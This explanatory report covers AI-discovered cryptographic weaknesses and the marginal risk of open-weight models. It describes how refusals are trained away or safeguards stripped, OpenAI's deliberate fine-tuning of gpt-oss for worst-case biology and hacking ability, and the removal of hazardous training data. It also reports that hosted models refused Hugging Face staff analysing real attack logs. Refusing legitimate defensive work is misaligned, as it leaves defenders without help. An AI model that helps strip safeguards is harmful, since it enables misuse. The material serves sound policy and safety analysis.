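On 2 December, two days after the papers came out, America's National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency, which protects the government's classified networks and also spies on foreign ones, did not say which systems. Many readers assumed that it meant the lattice papers, but three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that it did not.

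| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's lattice papers | The undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Before December | Outside cryptographers and the US government receive drafts | Anthropic and OpenAI report their findings to the US government, on dates they have not given |
| 25–29 November | News leaks, and rumours spread that AI has broken RSA | – |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers and CIRG publishes its assessment | – |
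| 2 December | – | The NSA announces the discoveries and eight technology companies support its guidance |
| 3 December | NIST says it remains confident in its post-quantum standards | Google and Mozilla announce moves away from P-256, a common elliptic curve |
| 5 December | The two companies say the papers are unrelated to the weaknesses | The two companies confirm that they found the weaknesses |

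According to the joint statement, researchers at the two companies separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

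The government's messages were hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, it joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director in stating that recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, the security analyst Steve Povolny argues that the two statements concern different questions. Attackers can't read everyone's traffic today, but they can record it and decrypt it once they have a method. An organisation whose data must stay secret for twenty years therefore has to worry sooner than one whose data only needs to stay secret until next week.

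This is a sensible reading, but people had to work it out for themselves. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributed to the NSA something the agency had not said. Arab News reported that the British government told the public there was "no imminent risk" to everyday encryption and that they should keep their devices up to date.

### Guessing the secret

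Somebody worked out the title of Anthropic's paper before the papers appeared. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he knew of the paper from a briefing, posted a hash of its title on 29 November. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. It is easy to compute from the text and practically impossible to reverse, so it lets a person prove later that he knew something without revealing it now. But anyone who can guess the text can check the guess by computing its hash, and by the next morning somebody had found the title this way. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a string of secret random characters to the title before computing the hash.

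The NSA had a similar problem, because only a few public-key methods are in wide use and it had to tell people which weak ones to replace. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's guidance listed several methods for removal, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, without calling any of them broken. The guidance also accepted RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap.

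Outsiders read this list for clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from it that the hidden discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, said a reliable source had told him of a break in P-256, one of these curves, though he warned that cryptographers use the word "broken" more loosely than other people. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the investor Nic Carter suggests that the discovery could be a faster way to factor numbers or to solve the problem behind elliptic curves. Neither company has confirmed any of this, but a hostile laboratory could read the same posts and start its own search with elliptic curves.

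A hint about a weakness can help attackers find it, but leaving the hint out of a warning can delay the repair. As an invented example, suppose that a hostile laboratory has a 20% chance each year of finding the weakness unaided, and that without a warning it would take four years to replace the vulnerable systems. The laboratory then has about a 59% chance of finding the weakness before the systems are replaced. If a public warning doubles the annual chance to 40% but cuts the replacement time to six months, that 59% falls to about 23%. If people ignore the warning and still take four years, it rises to about 87%. A warning with a hint in it is therefore worth giving only if the people who receive it act quickly.

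### Alarm, money and suspicion

The rumours in November were much worse than the results. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that CIRG's launch made matters worse, because people took the existence of a group of eminent cryptographers as a sign of catastrophe. The launch was an attention hazard, even though the group was meant to calm people down.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed everyone who had kept the secret for weeks. Both have a point about the lattice papers. Anthropic already believed that the attack had no practical use, and saying so during the weekend of rumours would have given attackers very little. The company declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal, whose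 article Hindustan Times also ran as *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. Thezvi replies that critics were blaming Anthropic for other people's coverage, and that many wrongly concluded there was nothing more to find.

Bitcoin's price hardly moved after the papers came out. It had traded between $57,500 and $62,000 since 24 November, and was $60,318 a few hours after publication. By 3 December, the day after the NSA's announcement, it had fallen 7.1% in 24 hours to about $56,000, and ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had fallen 7.0%. Traders may have been reacting to the warning, which named no algorithm and so might have applied to their coins. But cryptocurrency prices often move that much for other reasons, and a single day's fall isn't enough to establish the cause.

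Anthropic's shares, which had only recently begun trading, rose 15.5% on 30 November. The papers did not appear until that night, so investors were buying on rumours or other news. A company that gains from frightening stories about its own product has a motive to encourage them, and Knodel describes the industry as getting ahead of "a story it helped create". For Mythos, AISI's test removes some of this suspicion. Outsiders have no such test for the undisclosed weaknesses, but they can look at what the companies are spending. A company is less likely to rebuild its own security in a hurry over a danger it doesn't believe in than to exaggerate that danger for publicity. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Google and Mozilla have also begun to move.

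### What the delay can buy

The companies defend secrecy on the grounds that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but the time defenders need varies widely. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June gives American agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. Few agencies will be ready by mid-2027.

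Moving faster is also risky, because a hurried change can take down important systems. Soghoian fears a repeat of the rush before 2000, when companies rewrote old software that could not handle the new date, but this time without years of planning and testing. He also criticises NIST for naming no algorithms in its statement of 3 December. A list of the affected algorithms would help a hospital with a small technical staff decide what to replace first, but it would also confirm to attackers which of the guesses was right.

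Replacing the encryption algorithms can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. A spy who copied a user's encrypted email last year can read it whenever he learns the method for breaking the old encryption, even if she has since installed a software patch. Keeping the method secret is the only protection left for those messages, which is a reason to withhold it even after everyone has upgraded. Because the method would expose old messages, thieves also have a reason to target the companies. In CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology says AI companies must guard their models like national security assets. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security.

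Secrecy will not last indefinitely. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is a good one, and Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in their statement. It also limits what they can promise. If others will make the same discoveries, withholding the method will keep it secret for months or years, and the companies can't know which.

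The American government knows more than the public it is warning, and the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian says only people with access to classified information can say whether the government already knew of these weaknesses. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the underlying mathematics. As he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

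Anthropic handled the lattice papers differently, at least after it published them. CIRG had two weeks to review the results and then issued a signed judgment that other cryptographers could check against the papers. In the same document, the group asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A similar group could examine the undisclosed weaknesses in confidence and report only whether they are real and how soon people should replace the affected systems. Outsiders would still have to trust the group, but its members would not be selling the model or collecting the intelligence.

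## What risk does publishing a model's weights add?

The risk added by publishing a model's weights depends on what people could already do without them. Open image models have made it much easier to produce sexual deepfakes, whereas a chatbot slightly weaker than those already available to download may add very little risk. Developers have to estimate the added risk before release, because afterwards they cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them.

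### What the developer gives up

When outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview through other people's accounts, Anthropic could still shut those accounts. If it had published the weights, it could not have cut off people who had downloaded them. People had already copied GPT-4chan by the time Hugging Face blocked it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still considers removal from such a site a significant barrier for many casual misusers.

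Publishing a model's weights also makes faults harder to fix. A company can fix a hosted model for every user at once, but with an open model it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests speeding up the switch by releasing a safer model that makes the harmful one obsolete. That might work for most users, but somebody who wants the harmful behaviour has no reason to switch.

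The developer also can no longer see what users ask for. Some monitoring is still possible, because many people run open models on commercial hosting services. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that dedicated hosts know which models they are running, so a developer could arrange some checks with them. Nobody monitors a model that a person runs at home. Labels on generated images are also easier to avoid, because a hosted service can add a hidden watermark to every picture, but someone who downloads the model can remove the code that adds it.

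Users can remove a model's refusals by training it further. The UK AI Security Institute reports that undoing current defences against such tampering takes only minutes and dozens of training examples. Few users have the skill to do this, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else. The researchers work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.

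Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the training data is harmless. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model on ordinary customer-service transcripts may make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Developers have imperfect control over how people use hosted models. People jailbreak the models, and some developers let customers fine-tune them in ways that override the safeguards. Publishing the weights gives up that control entirely, so an official comparing the two kinds of release should find out how much control hosting provides.

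### What other people gain

Outsiders can study an open model much more closely than a hosted one. Some research on how models work requires the weights, and other studies require a model without filters. For example, a researcher simulating how people behave online may need the model to write nasty posts as well as pleasant ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. But a researcher who has only the weights can't see the training data, so she may be unable to trace a bias to its source or check whether the data included the questions in a test.

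Privacy is a simpler benefit. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. A security team can keep its source code private in the same way, and it can keep using the model if a supplier changes its terms.

Open weights also spare smaller companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and the leading models now cost hundreds of millions. A start-up that downloads a model can spend its money on adapting it, perhaps for a language that the big companies neglect. It can also decide for itself what the model may discuss. This increases competition among businesses that use AI, though it does little to change how few companies supply the chips.

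### Measuring the added risk

The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights depends on the alternative. Suppose that existing tools let 100 criminals find exploitable flaws in software. That number would rise to 120 if a company offered Sieve, the imaginary flaw-finding model, as a monitored service, and to 200 if it published the weights. Publishing therefore adds 100 criminals compared with not releasing Sieve, but 80 compared with the monitored service. Both figures are correct, and people can argue about the risk without noticing that they are using different comparisons.

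Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps to make such assumptions explicit. They work through two examples, including sexual deepfakes, which are sexual images of real people made or altered without their consent.

| Step | What the analyst does | Sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Names the misuse, the likely culprits and their resources | Individuals and online groups make images of celebrities or people they know |
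| Existing risk | Describes the harm without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping tools |
| Existing defences | Lists the technical and legal protections | Platforms can take images down, and a charity coordinates removals across them |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Compares the harm with and without open models | A user can tune an open model to depict a chosen person, and novices can then use the tuned copy |
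| Ease of defence | Considers how protections could improve | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but sites can remove models tailored for abuse |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | States what could make the answer wrong | Abusers may move to anonymous or encrypted services |

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that the plausible defences are hard to apply. The fourth step matters most. Photoshop takes some skill and a fair amount of time for each picture, but once somebody has tuned a model to depict a particular woman and shared it, a classmate with no skill can make as many pictures of her as he likes.

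The paper acknowledges that its framework has limits. The framework leaves out the benefits of release, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to publish. It also covers only misuse that somebody has thought of. The paper applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six left out or only partly covered at least one step. Those six studies can't show on their own that open models increased the danger, though this doesn't make them wrong.

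### The harm on record

The clearest record of harm from open models is in sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues report that people had used them to make vast amounts of it in the two years before February 2024, and cite several incidents with real victims. By 2020, people had used a single bot on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. That bot used older techniques and predates Stable Diffusion, so it belongs in the second step, as part of the existing risk. One count for open models is the 997 archived models in the *Monet* survey, but a single model can produce any number of pictures, so this figure gives little idea of how many people they have hurt.

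People also use open image models to make sexual images of children. Kapoor and colleagues warn that this material may overwhelm police, whose resources are already limited. Investigators have to work out whether a realistic picture shows a real child who needs help, so large numbers of generated pictures leave them less time to find those children. Bengio and colleagues find that these kinds of abuse are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. The evidence therefore shows that open image models have added harm, but not how much. Some governments have responded by banning tools made to produce sexual images of children.

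There is less evidence on cyberattacks. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had automatic tools for finding flaws and defenders could use the new models too. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos puts both assumptions in doubt. An open model of similar ability would give attackers the same tool as defenders, who are already struggling to repair the flaws Mythos has found. The judgment was reasonable for the models of 2024, but a model like Mythos needs a new analysis.

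Since then, more evidence has emerged of attackers using AI. Bengio and colleagues cite security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. Those companies can examine records of their own hosted services but have no such records for a model running on a criminal's computer, so the evidence probably understates how often attackers use open models, by an amount nobody can measure.

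There is no comparable record of harm for biological weapons. Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for an attack. Those studies were of older models, and by 2025 several companies were adding safeguards to new ones because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

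These records differ partly because the harms differ. A sexual deepfake can hurt someone as soon as it circulates, and victims or platforms may find it. Advice about a pathogen does no harm until somebody obtains the materials, does the laboratory work and releases the result. Fewer people want to do that, and most of them would fail, so a few years without an incident prove little about the risk, as with the bird flu papers. The long record of abusive images doesn't show that open models are dangerous in biology either.

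### How small increases add up

A developer can pass a marginal-risk test by showing that its model is only slightly more dangerous than what is already available. The next developer can then do the same, using the first model as its baseline. Bengio and colleagues object that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable alone.

Suppose that 1,000 people can carry out a certain attack, and that a regulator allows any release that raises the number by no more than 10%. If each release raises it by the full 10%, the first brings it to 1,100 and the second to 1,210. After ten releases, about 2,594 people can carry out the attack, an increase of 159% that the regulator would not have allowed from a single model. Withdrawing the last model wouldn't bring the number back to 1,000, because people still have all ten.

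This is a good objection to using marginal risk alone, but the comparison is still useful. If a model adds no risk beyond that of models already available, blocking it won't protect anyone, however dangerous the existing ones are. A regulator could keep the comparison and add a limit on total risk, or measure every release against the risk in one fixed year. It would then have to update its figures as defences improve, since a better vaccine or a safer operating system can lower the total. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

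### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

Testing the version that a developer intends to publish is not enough, because attackers will be able to change it. A model that refuses every dangerous question would get a reassuring score, but the score is weak evidence of what the model could do once somebody removed the refusals.

OpenAI dealt with this problem before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They first trained it to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero and preserved its general ability. They then trained one copy on biology problems with access to a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

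They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. A criminal gang would struggle to match those resources, but a large state perhaps would not. Stating the assumption was useful because a result is meaningful only for a particular kind of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers always specify the attacker before they test, including the attacker's skills, money, organisation and time.

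The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from other companies. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to simulate the access an attacker would have after getting past its safeguards.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
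| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological attack | Lower | No clear difference from three models |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | Not compared |
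| Attacks on simulated networks | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

The biology training improved the model's performance on written questions about biological attacks. Its score rose from about zero, because it had refused to answer, to above the researchers' approximate expert score of 20%. The model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that task. A novice would need this practical skill because laboratory work often goes wrong.

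The hacking training barely helped. The original model already answered the hacking questions, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and stopping too soon. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching a copy of a program on their own computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network would probably get caught.

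Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what was possible. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open models made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous, because the researchers trained it for misuse but tested the others as released. With similar training, the other models might have closed the gap.

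The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk if it can give a novice meaningful help that lets them create a known threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, but in July 2025 it had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. A model close to o3 was therefore not very far behind one that OpenAI already handled with extra caution. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although the non-profit SecureBio helped run the four outside tests.

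The researchers acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full ability. They used a small training dataset and simple tools, and many of the scores were uncertain by several percentage points. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This is right if "safe" means certain to be safe, but officials should still lower their estimate of the risk when a serious attempt to produce a dangerous version fails.

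In 2025, Wallace and colleagues already thought developers should consider total risk as well as marginal risk, and expected that small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued. Their results are good evidence about gpt-oss but much weaker evidence about models released since.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can train away a model's refusals, developers could instead avoid teaching it the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on sensitive biology. The researchers first searched for suspicious terms to find those documents. In one version of the filter, a small model then checked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of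 the computing needed for training.

The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics and did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of text in 10,000 rounds of training, but the models mostly did not learn it. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred rounds of such training.

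That is a large improvement, but the attacks still needed little computing power, since each took less than a day on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the much less dangerous dataset and tests used in the study. Their argument is plausible for a lone amateur, but a state weapons programme may already have the documents.

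Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When given a relevant scientific abstract, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, added after training, made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied documents at the same time. A person who can find the right document can often read it without a model's help, which may make the problem smaller, but a model could still explain passages that the person found too difficult.

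OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on a narrow set of topics, whereas halving a dataset may leave enough for a model to learn the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues also used small, weak models and tested them mainly with multiple-choice questions. Their method might be less effective on a much more capable model, which can infer more from what it has learned.

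Filtering training data seems to work better for removing facts than for changing behaviour. Other researchers have filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. Hacking knowledge is also hard to filter out, because a model that writes and corrects software well has learned much of what it needs to find flaws, and removing that knowledge would also remove the coding ability that most customers want.

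The UK AI Security Institute ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important measures for open models. Full access lets testers alter the model as an attacker would. The ranking is the best guess of the institute's technical staff, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't independent support for that study. The ranking is still sensible, because both measures take effect before release, when the developer can change its mind.

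Releasing a model in stages leaves time for safety testing before its weights are published. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of choosing a release channel to suit the risk, but Z.AI helped write the framework in which they cite it.

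### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models have usually been ahead of the best open ones, so dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in models whose developers can control access. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. The AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. These estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap narrowed between February and July.

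The gap also depends on the task. According to Zhang, DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale, an open model from December 2025, scored higher on many reasoning tests than OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then four months old. But developers have an interest in choosing benchmarks on which their models do well.

An open model can be dangerous even when it lags behind the leading models. A criminal may get more from a model that is six months out of date and does whatever he asks than from a better one that refuses and whose provider records his requests. The delay helps defenders if they can finish their repairs in time. Repairs to the flaws that Mythos found were still far behind in September, so an open model of similar ability released within four to seven months of Mythos would find most of those flaws unrepaired.

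## Who is delayed when a model is withheld?

Withholding an AI model delays only people who can't get its capabilities another way. A foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights, and a rich criminal group can buy access through a middleman. The security team at a small hospital can't do either, and it may lack the staff and hardware to run a large open model when one appears. Withholding a model that finds software flaws might therefore delay the hospital longer than the intelligence service. Whether this makes withholding a mistake depends on how quickly each group can find a substitute and what it would do with one.

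### The best delay for a software flaw

Economists studied a similar problem before AI could find software flaws. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long a body such as CERT should give a vendor to write a patch before making a flaw public. Early publication helps attackers, but the prospect of publication makes vendors work faster, so the best deadline gives the vendor enough time to write a patch without letting it put off the work. The software industry settled on 90 days, sometimes with a 30-day extension.

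Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that this arrangement works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers find it on their own, and most users can install the patch before attackers work out from it how to exploit the flaw. AI undermines all these conditions by making flaws easy to find and by cutting the time from patch to working attack from days or weeks to hours.

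Delaying the release of an AI model has the same weakness. It helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers get a similar model elsewhere.

### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three groups. Skilled attackers look for a substitute if a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get, so their number grows as access becomes easier. Defenders are many separate maintainers and organisations. Because they know different programs, together they can protect more than one laboratory could.

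The developer chooses among four policies. It can control access to the AI model, by keeping it on its own servers or restricting it in some other way. It can give selected defenders a head start and then publish the weights, which Commey calls a defender-first window. Or it can publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards, but Commey assumes that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, while making defensive work 13% less productive.

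Under controlled access, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Commey assumes exponential waiting times, so a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long it has been looking, and its average wait is one divided by its rate. The paper's baseline rates, which are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, skilled attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

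The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Release gives everyone the capability at once, but at year t it adds nothing for groups that would have had a substitute by then. In expectation, release therefore adds a fraction e^(−λt) of the capability at year t.

| Time since the decision | Added for skilled attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunists with no substitute |
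|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | Nearly 1 |
| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | Nearly 1 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | Nearly 1 |

After one year, release has helped defenders more than the skilled attackers who most worried the developer. This is the best argument against withholding, but it has two limits. First, opportunists gain more than either group, because withholding would have kept nearly all of them out. Second, the table assumes that the capability is equally useful to attackers and defenders. In Commey's baseline, it is slightly more useful to attackers (1.10 against 0.95), which makes the one-year gains nearly equal, at 0.43 for skilled attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

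Release could also help attackers more than defenders. If defenders found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and skilled attackers at 0.2, release would add 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders. The rates might differ this way if defenders could easily buy a similar product from a seller that checks customers' identities.

Defenders who have an account with a hosted model can still be refused help. In July 2026, AI agents from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face. Leading hosted models refused to help the site's staff analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey treats this as one example rather than a test, since nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how long the refusals delay defenders.

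### When release becomes the better choice

In a simplified version of the model, Commey finds that faster substitution always strengthens the case for release. There may be a threshold for the substitution rate, λ_S, above which release is better than controlled access.

As an invented example, suppose that skilled attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the capability permanently from today, and that release would bring everyone else 40 units of benefit after subtracting the harm done by opportunists. Under controlled access, the skilled attackers eventually find a substitute, so they still do some of the harm. Commey discounts later harm at a rate of 0.35 a year, which leaves 100 × λ_S/(λ_S + 0.35) units.

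At the baseline rate of 0.95, that comes to 73 units. Withholding prevents 27 units of harm but gives up 40 units of benefit, so release is better. The two policies are equally good at a rate of about 0.53, or an average wait of 1.9 years. If attackers would take longer than that on average, the developer should withhold.

In some cases there is no threshold above which release is better. If the harm done by opportunists would outweigh the 40 units of benefit, release would be worse than withholding even if every foreign spy already had the capability. "They'll get it anyway" is therefore an incomplete argument for release, because it is true of only some attackers.

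### Can defenders finish in time?

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. It is a real example of a head start for defenders, although Anthropic did not promise to publish the weights afterwards. In Commey's version, a head start works only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

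Let τ be the length of the window in years and μ the rate at which defenders finish, so that they take 1/μ years on average. The probability that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The probability that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end gives the chance of success:

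μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. If the deployment rate is 2 a year and the window is six months (both illustrative values), with λ_S at its baseline of 0.95, the factors are 0.68 and 0.77, which multiply to give the defenders a chance of about 0.52.

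Doubling the window to a year raises the chance to 0.64, and an endless window would raise it only to 0.68. Doubling the deployment rate while keeping the six-month window raises it to 0.74. On these numbers, a developer would do more good by helping people install patches faster than by waiting another six months.

Nobody has measured μ properly, but Anthropic's records suggest that it can be very low. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 (Anthropic, 2026). If unpatched reports accumulated steadily between those dates, maintainers were fixing each one at a rate of about 0.4 a year. A six-month window would then have about a 15% chance of success for a typical flaw.

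This rough estimate may be too low, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly and because companies tend to fix their own code faster than volunteers do. But a patch protects only the users who install it, so the rate of actual protection may be lower. The records are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202.

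The same programme's average patch time gives a far higher rate, but it covers only finished patches and so leaves out the slow ones. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would make μ about 26. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

The rate μ may also fall as the tool improves, which Commey's formula leaves out because it treats μ as fixed. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. In late October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October" and cited a report that emergency responders were under strain.

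Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts. They simulate a race in weekly rounds, in which an attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack while a defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch. When both sides moved from an old AI model to one as good as Mythos, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender was hardly better off, because the attacker had fewer steps to complete. Giving Mythos to the defender first brought the frequency back to 0.27, and the best head start was 24 weeks. A head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which pair of AI models they compared.

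The attacker in their race, however, gets the new AI model only when the developer releases it. At Commey's baseline rate, skilled attackers would have about a 35% chance of finding a substitute within those 24 weeks. The head start also depends heavily on the number of flaws. It was 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two, and Mythos found thousands. Landolt and colleagues got their success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts, though they took the average time to fix flaws, 63 days, from industry data. Their result supports considering a head start but gives little reason to choose 24 weeks.

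### Each policy wins somewhere

Commey then compares the four policies in a fuller model, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one. He scores each policy at the baseline and counts how often it scores highest across 2,048 combinations of inputs. The scores have no natural unit, but higher is better.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
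|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access comes out best 7.7% of the time with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The best window at the baseline, 1.72 years, is close to the two-year maximum he allowed, so he warns against treating it as a recommendation.

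Whether controlled access wins depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly skilled attackers find substitutes. It wins 2.5% of the combinations in which opportunistic misuse is lowest and 38.2% of those in which it is highest. By comparison, it wins 25.3% of the combinations in which skilled attackers are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those in which they are fastest. So an official who has shown that foreign spies will soon have a capability still needs to find out how many ordinary criminals would use it.

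### How much depends on the assumptions

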